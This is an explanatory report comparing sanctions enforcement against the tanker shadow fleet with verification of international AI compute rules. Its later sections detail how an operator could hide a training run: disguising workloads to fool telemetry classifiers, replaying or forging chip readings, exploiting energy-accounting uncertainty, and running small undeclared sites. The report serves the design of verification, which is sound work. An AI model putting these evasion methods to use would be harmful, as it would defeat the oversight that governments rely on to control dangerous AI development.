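Warships also have the right of visit, which lets them stop and inspect a foreign merchant ship on the high seas. According to CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre, the warship must reasonably suspect piracy, slavery or unauthorised broadcasting, or that the ship has no nationality or secretly shares the warship's own. The convention defines unauthorised broadcasting as radio and television programmes for the general public, so the term doesn't cover false AIS messages.

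A false position therefore doesn't justify boarding a ship on the high seas, but a false flag can. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala*, which was flying Djibouti's flag. The authorities said Djibouti had no record of the ship, so they treated it as stateless, and a stateless ship has no right to freedom of navigation. Tracking evidence can show investigators which ships' papers to check. Using another ship's identity is probably riskier for a crew than reporting a false position, because a registry can confirm that the ship it belongs to is somewhere else or no longer exists.

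### Starting again under a new flag

Even when a flag state acts, its main penalty is to remove the ship from its register. RUSI says that a ship removed for breaching sanctions can often find a new flag within days. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, they quickly moved to Gabon's register, which was run by a private company in the United Arab Emirates. Panama has removed more than 650 ships since 2019, but smaller registries, including those of Cameroon, Comoros and Sierra Leone, have accepted ships that others removed.

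The convention forbids a ship to change flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registry has really changed. This does little to stop flag hopping, because these owners can buy a quick change of registry. The new flag state may know nothing of the earlier case and has no duty to continue it. If the owner also sells the ship to a new shell company and renames it, an investigator has to work out again who is responsible.

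The permanent IMO number should prevent this, since sanctions lists can use it to follow a renamed ship. The IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* explains that the organization's public ship database marks a ship as flying a "false flag" once the supposed flag state confirms that it never registered the ship. The status changes when the ship registers elsewhere, so a buyer or port that checks only the current status could miss the earlier fraud.

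IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), issued in June, recommend that a registry verify the owner and the IMO number, screen the parties against sanctions lists, and demand proof that the previous registry has deleted the ship. These checks would make flag hopping much harder if every registry did them, but the guidelines are voluntary. A registry that earns fees from ships nobody else will accept has little reason to adopt them. RUSI counted only 13 members in a scheme for sharing information about ships between registries.

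Some owners claim a flag without registering their ships. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026) reports that the IMO Legal Committee counted 529 ships falsely flying a country's flag in the past year. Nearly 40 member states had found their flags misused. Owners who do this avoid a registry's questions, but they also give a warship grounds to board the ship.

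### How large is the shadow fleet?

In December 2023, the IMO agreed on a resolution that defines the shadow fleet as ships engaged in illegal operations to get round sanctions, evade safety or environmental rules, avoid insurance costs or carry on other illegal activity, a definition repeated in the UK government's *The shadow fleet a call to action*. The resolution also calls on member states to promote measures that prevent these operations. According to Lloyd's List, the resolution grew out of concern about unsafe tanker practices, especially transfers of oil between ships in international waters, beyond the reach of port inspectors. The IMO can only urge its members to act and has no power to act against a ship itself, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Expresses Grave Concern as it Moves to Rein in Shadow Fleet*.

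The word "illegal" is also hard to apply, because EU and British sanctions don't bind other countries. A ship registered in Gabon that carries Russian oil to India might not be breaking either country's laws. Counting only ships that have broken a law that binds them would give a lower total than counting every ship in a trade that Western governments want to stop.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
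|---|---|---|
| EU, November 2026 | Ships on its Russia sanctions list | More than 690 |
| UK, June 2026 | Russian shadow fleet ships under its sanctions | Almost 600 |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2026 | Ageing ships serving Russia | More than 700 |
| Centre for International Law, 2025 | Tankers serving Russia, Iran and Venezuela | 600 to 1,400 |
| Windward, first quarter of 2026 | Ships in any sanctioned trade | More than 2,100 |

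The EU's figure comes from a commissioner's speech reported in FleetLeaks' *EU Commissioner Outlines Upcoming Sanctions Against Russian Refineries and Shadow Fleet* (2026). It is consistent with the official count in July, when the EU added 41 ships to the 632 already listed, according to *21st package of sanctions*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The list includes ships that carry military equipment or stolen Ukrainian grain, and since July the EU can also list ships that refuel the tankers. The British figure comes from gCaptain's *British Forces Intercept Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026), a Reuters report, and Britain added 11 more ships in November. Governments decide when to add ships to both lists, so a longer list doesn't prove that the fleet has grown.

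The *CIL Guide to Tracking Dark Fleet 2025* (2025), from the Centre for International Law, a research institute in Singapore, gives the widest range. Windward has the highest count, but it sells tracking services. The Atlantic Council's *The threats posed by the global shadow fleet* estimates that about 17 percent of all oil tankers worldwide belong to the fleet.

The Ministry of Defence also estimates that the 700 or so ships serving Russia carry 75 percent of the country's sanctioned oil, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian Shadow Fleet Defies Western Sanctions* (2026), a republished BBC report. This is the fleet's share of the oil that is moving, so it doesn't show how much oil Russia would have sold without sanctions.

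### Two tankers that were stopped

In December 2025 US forces seized the *Skipper*, the tanker that had broadcast a position off Guyana while satellite images showed it near Venezuela. The United States had sanctioned it in 2022 for alleged smuggling. It was reportedly flying Guyana's flag, which Guyana's government said it had not authorised, according to Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear*.

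US Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that federal agents had executed a seizure warrant against a tanker used to carry sanctioned oil from Venezuela and Iran. The warrant gave them authority under American law. Guyana had disowned the ship's flag, which mattered under international law because a properly registered ship would have been under Guyana's jurisdiction on the high seas. Neither the warrant nor the flag's status depended on the ship's false position reports, though those reports suggest that somebody wanted to hide where the oil came from.

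The images had been public for about three weeks before the seizure, but they may not have led to it. US officials did not disclose how they found the ship and may have been following it by other means all along.

The second tanker, the *Smyrtos*, seems to have been stopped without anyone exposing a false position. It left the Russian port of Ust-Luga on 5 June 2026 with more than 100,000 tonnes of crude and declared Port Said in Egypt as its destination. British commandos boarded it in the English Channel on 14 June. Reuters and The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) describe the operation without mentioning any false position. Ordinary tracking would probably have been enough to find the ship, because it was already on the British and EU sanctions lists and sailed through one of the world's busiest waterways.

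According to The Maritime Executive, British forces boarded the *Smyrtos* under the right of visit because they suspected that it had no nationality despite its Cameroonian flag. The same article reports that the boarding took place in British territorial waters. The right of visit was written for the high seas, so Britain may also have relied on its powers as a coastal state, or the article may have the location wrong.

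Stopping this one ship took helicopters, a frigate, a minehunter and French support. National Crime Agency officers then searched its papers while it went to an anchorage. Other European countries have often had to release the tankers they stopped once the courts had dealt with the irregular paperwork.

### Has monitoring failed because the trade continues?

There is a good case that exposing false reports has not stopped the ships. Hundreds of them are on public lists and analysts publish their false tracks, but most of Russia's sanctioned oil still travels on such ships. By mid-November the *Smyrtos* was the only one British forces had stopped since the government extended their boarding powers on 25 March, according to FleetLeaks' *Smyrtos Remains Only Shadow Fleet Tanker Stopped by UK* (2026). Reuters found that about as many sanctioned ships passed through British waters after those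 powers were announced as before. The Atlantic Council judges that sanctions on individual vessels have been only marginally effective.

These facts show weak enforcement rather than weak detection. Britain knew the names of almost 600 ships and boarded one. Better satellite coverage would not have changed that, because the government lacked legal grounds, spare warships or the willingness to risk a clash with Russia, and probably all three. A verifier of AI rules could face the same problem if states agreed on how to detect a false declaration but not on how to respond to one.

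Boardings alone probably deter few owners, as a rough calculation suggests. RUSI reports that Britain had challenged 343 ships in the Channel by July 2025, or about 40 a month. If suspect ships still pass at that rate, about 300 did so between late March and mid-November 2026, and British forces boarded one. Suppose a seizure costs the owners a $30 million ship and 600,000 barrels of oil at $60 each, a total of $66 million. Spread over 300 voyages, that is $220,000 per voyage, or about 37 cents a barrel. The prices are invented, and the true cost would be lower because owners often get their ships back. Having to sell the same cargo at a discount of $10 a barrel would cost $6 million on every voyage.

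Insurance Journal's *EU Announces New Sanctions on Companies and Individuals Over Russian Oil* (2025) reported in December that Russia had adapted to most measures and was still selling millions of barrels to India and China, though below world prices. Buyers can demand a discount because Russia has fewer customers, and the import bans and price cap would have caused some discount even without ship tracking. Nobody has worked out how much of it is due to monitoring.

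Access to ports and services offers somewhat clearer evidence. According to the EEAS, the EU bars listed ships from its ports and bans companies from providing them with a broad range of maritime services. The Brussels Times' *EU escalates pressure on Russia’s 'shadow fleet' with wider sanctions* (2026) reports that the EU removed 11 ships from the list in April 2026 after they returned to compliance. That is few compared with the more than 600 ships listed, but it means a few owners valued getting off the list more than the trade.

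Insurance checks work in a similar way. Britain and its northern European neighbours ask passing tankers to show proof of insurance. Answering is voluntary, but RUSI found the scheme effective with ships that depend on access to European ports. Other ships avoid the checks. In August 2025 the sanctioned tanker *Blue*, carrying Russian crude to India, appeared off Ireland under a false Benin flag, and RUSI assumes it was avoiding the checks in the Channel. Some ships obtained false cover from Ro Marine, a sham insurer based in Norway. Operators would have little reason to pay for forged papers or a longer route if failing the checks had no consequences.

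The British armed forces minister, Louise Sandher-Jones, told Parliament that changes in behaviour were raising the cost of moving sanctioned oil and that escort duty was putting demands on Russia's navy. She has an interest in saying so and gave no figures. However, RUSI records that Russia did provide escorts, sending a fighter jet to protect one tanker and a missile-armed corvette to protect two others.

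The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group, found that sanctions had also contributed to an increase in ships transferring to the Russian flag, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues and Shadow Fleet Support Network* (2026). A tanker with a genuine Russian registration is easier to identify than one with a forged Cameroonian registration. But it is harder to stop, because a warship can no longer claim to suspect that it is stateless, and Russia, the state responsible for disciplining it, is also selling the oil.

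## Can a training run be disguised from instruments that watch the chips?

A coastguard can send an aircraft to look at a suspect tanker, but an inspector in a declared data centre can't tell by looking whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The verifier needs measurements to tell the difference, and an operator hiding a training run will try to distort them.

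Studies published in 2026 suggest that an operator can hide training from an instrument it can't tamper with, but only by wasting a lot of computing power. Faking the readings that chips report about themselves would take almost no resources, and today's chips have little protection against it.

### Why training leaves a different trace

When a finished model produces an answer, a process called inference, data goes through its layers in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change and an optimiser update to make the changes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period or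 reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single chip and report that the optimiser update is the easiest of these steps to recognise. They think the chip spends most of the update waiting for data to move in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Training also uses memory differently, because the chip has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

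Power use in a large training run also rises and falls in a regular cycle, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results and wait for the slowest before starting again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second in which power falls by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. Inference has no such shared cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times.

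### What the chips report about themselves

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a verifier could recognise training from figures that Nvidia chips already report. Every second, they collected nine readings from each chip: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. None of these readings reveals a model's weights or training data, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip.

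The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other jobs, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs. A random forest, a program that combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, predicted from 30 seconds of readings whether a chip was training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time.

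That average includes disguises the program had already learned. In April, Ansari (2026) noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari then did so over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, measured how many got past the existing detector, and retrained it. After retraining on a disguise, the detector caught it every time. To estimate how the detector would perform on an unfamiliar disguise, they retrained it on all the disguises except one and tested it on the one left out.

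| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the earlier detector | Caught after retraining on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other jobs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the signs over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
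| 5 | Disguises designed with full knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last column averages 92.2 percent, or 95.2 percent without the fifth round. An operator with a new kind of disguise would probably evade detection more often than this column suggests, because the detector had been retrained on disguises similar to the one it was tested on. The previous round's detector, which lacked that training, missed many more.

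The disguise that was hardest to detect, at 43 percent, used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a light form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. LoRA adapts an existing model and can't build a large new one from scratch, so this weakness is less serious for a rule on large training runs than for a rule on giving existing models dangerous skills.

Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. In July 2026 *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that rival states would accept a detector only if both could inspect it, so every evader would know how it works. This is right for a treaty, so the 43–87 percent range is the relevant one there, but a national regulator can keep its detector private. As a partial remedy, the post suggests publishing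 the method but keeping the times and places of the measurements secret.

The tests used only 117 chip-hours in total and no machine with more than eight chips. Larger training runs may be easier to detect, because chips that train together have to exchange data constantly. The detector caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised runs that used several chips. It also worked on chip models it had never seen, as long as it had been trained on a variety of others. A detector trained on a single consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

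### The assumption behind the 98 percent

All these results assume that the readings are true. Rahman and Tajdari state that the operator must not be able to alter the values the chip returns or feed false ones into the verifier's system. AIS has no such protection, since the crew controls the equipment.

The assumption is reasonable when the suspect is a customer renting chips from a cloud company. The customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system, so the cloud company can take the readings itself. But when the suspect owns the data centre, it controls all the software between the chip and the verifier.

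Such an operator could skip the disguises in the table and, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay readings recorded during a permitted job while a hidden one runs. The classifier would then correctly label a genuine recording of inference as inference. More training examples would not help, for the same reason that no test of the AIS data alone can tell a real voyage to Khor al Zubair from a perfect copy of one.

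Rahman and Tajdari list three pieces of hardware protection that would justify the assumption:

1. A protected path from the chip's sensors to the monitoring program, so that the operator's software can't change a value on the way.
2. A digital signature on each reading, made with a key locked inside the chip, along with a fresh code from the verifier so that the operator can't reuse old readings.
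3. Secure boot, a check that the monitoring program is the approved one before it starts.

The first protection makes the value itself trustworthy. With only the second, the verifier would receive a signed message that may still contain a false value, as coastguards will with VDES.

### How far away is protected hardware?

No chip on the market offers all three. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Nvidia's chips can prove their identity and encrypt a customer's work, but these features do not protect the readings. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have already broken the encryption feature at low cost.

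Baker and colleagues are cautious about security features inside chips in general. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. A flaw in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Nvidia shipped roughly four million chips to data centres in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies had designed or made.

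Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed building the monitor into the chip, which would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. A verifier could then check these copies against the developer's record of the training. Later designs count operations directly. Ansari describes one that would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

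The obstacle is therefore time, not silicon area. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chipmakers began now, the protection would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari found no working prototype of the counting designs, and chipmakers have little commercial reason to start.

Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that a verifier could use before then, even if the operator controls both the chip and the computer it sits in. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer should come late. They used four kinds of puzzle, each occupying a different part of the chip. One is a large matrix multiplication, because such multiplications make up more than 90 percent of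 the arithmetic in language models. Another tests whether data is stored in the chip's own memory, which is much faster to read than memory elsewhere.

This requires the operator to do work instead of supplying a reading it could forge. However, the puzzles use considerable power, and a late answer shows that the chip was busy but not what it was doing. Monfared and colleagues describe the timings as indicators of use, not proofs.

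### Measuring power from outside

The verifier can avoid the chip's own readings altogether by installing an independent sensor on the power supply.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 samples a second.

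They then recorded 680 disguised training runs of four kinds, and tested the detector on each kind after training it on the other three. In three of the four tests, it caught the disguised runs at least 99 percent of the time. The exception was again LoRA diluted with inference, which it caught 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule that detects the brief power dip of the optimiser update raised this to at least 98 percent. They wrote the rule for this disguise, so it may work less well against a new one. It also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to tune it.

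Putting a probe on every cable would be a large job in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter at the building's electricity supply would be enough. That meter would measure the combined power of everything inside, so they searched the total for the rhythm of synchronised training. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, which makes it harder to detect. Their method, borrowed from sonar, cuts five minutes of readings into short overlapping stretches and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one stretch to the next.

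The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute windows. A simpler test that expects a fixed rhythm caught 98 percent without drift but only 59 percent with slight drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33 percent at one.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knows the detector and its settings, as a treaty would require. They tried eight ways of disguising the schedule, and seven failed almost completely. The eighth, extreme variation in the amount of work per training step, hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows. Because a training run lasts far longer than five minutes, they combined the windows over a day and allowed one false alarm per thousand innocent runs. This test caught 87 percent of runs with the best disguise. Most of the remaining runs would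 have escaped however long the meter ran.

This evidence comes from simulated data centres, because companies keep real power records secret. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and had no real records to check it against. They also left out energy storage between the chips and the meter, which could flatten the power signal without slowing the training. Operators might lawfully install such storage to protect the grid from sudden swings. The verifier could respond by putting a meter between the storage and the chips.

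### What concealment costs the operator

A crew can falsify a ship's AIS position at almost no cost. To fool an independent power meter, an operator has to change the work the chips do, which makes training less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. They counted the inference mixed into the training as wasted, although a company with real customers would get some value from it.

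Kimpson and colleagues report that their one effective disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same quality. The range covers two versions, and the one that needed less compute was also the better disguise.

| Version of the disguise | Extra compute needed | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 267% | None after six hours |
| Second | 93% (81% after tuning) | 13% after a day |

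An operator would choose the second option, so the overhead of hiding from this meter is closer to 80 or 90 percent than to 267 percent. These figures come from a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading model, and the overhead could be higher or lower at full size.

Such a cost would deter some developers more than others. A company racing its competitors would find it hard to justify doubling the cost of its largest run. The LessWrong post notes that someone who wants a model for catastrophic misuse, and has no commercial motive, can pay and wait. The cost also deters only if the instrument is independent of the operator, because an operator who can forge the readings can train at full speed.

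### One hidden run among a thousand clusters

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare, as with deliberate AIS gaps. Rahman and Tajdari's detector has a recall of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. Suppose a verifier uses it to judge each of 1,000 clusters once, and one of them is secretly training a model. The detector will almost certainly flag that cluster, but it will also flag about 31 of the other 999, so only about one alarm in 32 will be correct.

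| Detector | Chance of catching the hidden run | Innocent clusters flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings, one judgement | 99% | 31 | 3% |
| Power meter, one five-minute window | 96% | 10 | 9% |
| Power meter over a day, best disguise | 87% | 1 | 47% |
| Two independent tests, each as good as the chip readings | 98% | 1 | 51% |

A verifier can improve the results in the first two rows by watching for weeks. Repeated judgements help less than they would if errors were independent, though, because errors probably come mainly from certain lawful jobs that resemble training, and those jobs will look the same the next day. A second test helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first, which is why radar adds more to AIS than a second AIS receiver does.

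The power meter has this weakness too, because it detects a rhythm but not its source. Kimpson and colleagues tested five non-training loads, such as a repeating scientific calculation and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Their most elaborate detectors labelled each one as training at least 97 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of the innocent clusters ran such loads, the verifier would get about ten more false alarms, and the share of alarms that were correct in the third row would fall from 47 percent to about 7 percent.

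An alarm should therefore lead to questions rather than an accusation. The captain of a ship that stops transmitting can say that the transmitter failed, and a data-centre operator will have similar excuses. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, Cankaya warns that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but that cheats will not fear detection if they can pass off violations as faults. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that ends in a finding of either error or intent.

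### Does the compute add up?

Workload classification is a way to infer what kind of job a chip is running. Even if a hidden run looks like inference, compute accounting can expose it by checking whether the declared jobs explain all the work the chips did.

Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, working at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

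100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the operator's declarations account for 90 percent of a data centre's 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The remaining 10 percent is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier has to account for about 97 percent of the work, and that share rises with the size of the data centre.

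| Chips | Work in 90 days (FLOP) | Unexplained share that could hide 10^25 | Unexplained share that could hide 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 32% | More than all of it |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.3% | 3.2% |

If disguising a training run requires 93 percent more compute, a run of 10^25 operations needs 1.9 × 10^25, which is only 6 percent of the example data centre's work. A hidden run of 10^26 would need 62 percent. The extra compute is therefore a serious obstacle to a run near the limit of what an operator can do, but a minor one to a run just above the EU threshold.

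The assumed 40 percent efficiency is also uncertain. The chips' theoretical maximum over the 90 days is 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so each percentage point of efficiency equals 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If an operator declares 40 percent but achieves 42, the difference is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a run above the EU threshold. A verifier must therefore know how fast the declared jobs should have run on those machines. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and power patterns that don't match the jobs.

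Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter would miss. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies. On Nvidia's A100 chip it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, let the verifier assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is:

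hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ cheapest energy cost of a hidden operation

Suppose the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work, which narrows its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, a range of 1.09. A hidden operation uses at least 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, the uncertainty about its energy use could hide work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about idle power adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed the chip's capacity because hidden work in a coarser number format runs twice as fast.

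This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. When Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job and a cheating one with the same total energy, the cheating job hid 41% of the chip's capacity. The true limit lies between the two figures.

Further checks lower the limit. The last column of the table below applies each limit to the 100,000-chip example, but only as an illustration, because the paper reports measurements of single A100 chips and gives no version of the formula for a whole building.

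| What the verifier adds, row by row | Hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of capacity | In the example data centre (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter and a confirmed number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| Re-running the declared work, with the clock speed known | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Assuming the hidden work resembles two AI jobs they measured | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Ruling out that the chip was cold and idle | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

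Even under the conditions in the last row, a developer could hide a training run of more than four times the EU threshold, though not one of 10^26 operations. Reaching that limit also requires a trustworthy reading of the chips' clock speed, which no verifier has today. Without one, re-running the declared work hardly lowers the limit, which stays at about one whole machine. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed from the chips' magnetic emissions, but they haven't tested this.

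Power accounting is thus too coarse to enforce a compute threshold by itself at a large site. It is more useful when combined with the search for a training rhythm, because hidden work whose energy total looks right may still have the wrong pattern. To defeat both checks, an operator would have to keep the energy total plausible and accept the overhead of breaking up the rhythm.

Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier keeps only the hashes, and can later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the matching data for a confidential check. An operator could still run a secret job, but sending the results out through those cables would create a record that it might have to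 explain.

Cankaya designs a verification system around such taps, arguing that compute totals are not enough to verify rules on how operators use models. The system uses existing components and can be added to existing chips, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs. Because the taps cover only cables, and a person could carry a model out on a storage drive, the system also needs guards or cameras to record who enters the building and which machines they touch.

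## Could chips or a data centre stay undeclared?

Power meters, network taps and guards help only in buildings that the verifier knows about. An operator who never declares a data centre avoids all of them, like a fishing boat that has never carried AIS. Radar can still find the boat, but a data centre is harder to pick out because it stands among millions of other buildings.

A verifier today could probably find an undeclared site with tens of thousands of AI chips, unless the owner made a great effort to hide it. It would probably miss a site with a thousand. A verifier can either search for buildings or count chips as they leave the factory and then track each one.

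### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more trust in counting chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to the data centre that installs it. A central registry would list who owns each chip and where it is. For the millions of chips already in use, countries would declare the locations, and inspectors would visit and check a random sample.

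The sample doesn't have to be large. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, then:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, checking 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site should hold 5,000 chips or 50,000. The inspectors have to pick the serial numbers from the registry themselves, because a dishonest host would pick chips that are there.

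Nobody has set up such a registry for the world's chips. The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten used them in July 2026 to estimate how much could be hidden.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Chips |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 million |
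| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has located (these overlap with the rows above) | 15%, or about 3 million |

Epoch AI can therefore name the owner of more than three-quarters of the chips, but can identify the building for fewer than one in six. It looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources, so a verifier with legal powers would locate more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain without a known owner after further work, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If they were all H100s, a million chips running at 40 percent of top speed would perform 10^27 FLOP in a month. One operator is unlikely to hold them all, but these figures leave it possible.

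The count also depends on the figure for total production. An error of 1 percent in 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, enough for a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors at the factories could remove this error for new chips but not for those already sold. Chips also leave the count lawfully when they fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, owners worldwide would retire about 90,000 chips a year, and a verifier would have to inspect the discarded chips to be sure that none still worked.

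### Searching for the building

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment is the best outward sign of an AI data centre. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that they would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, with an array of cooling towers outside. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array beside a small building looks unusual from above, though smaller sites don't have this sign.

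| H100-class chips | Power | Cooling seen from outside | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays, rare on small buildings | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 8 years | 289 days |

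The times assume that the chips run at 40 percent of top speed.

The satellite detection limit of about 10 MW comes from a single test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four used 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already do better.

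Electricity records offer a second way to search. A data centre uses almost as much power at night as by day, unlike an office block. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. At 0.1 MW, the site's power use would look like that of millions of American businesses. The verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and the operator could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment work only close by, so a verifier can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

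People may be harder to hide than machines. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Smaller sites need fewer people, so whistleblowing also works less well as a way to detect them.

### Why this task fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into stopping misuse of monitored chips, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

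The first two tasks deal with chips one at a time, so an inspector who can monitor a chip in a hall of 100,000 can also monitor it in a room of 100, although there would be more owners to watch and the cost would rise. As a crude fallback for both tasks, governments could halt production at the few known factories or cut the power to a monitored site. But they can't cut the power to a building they haven't found, and smaller sites are harder to find because they have weaker outward signs and more buildings resemble them.

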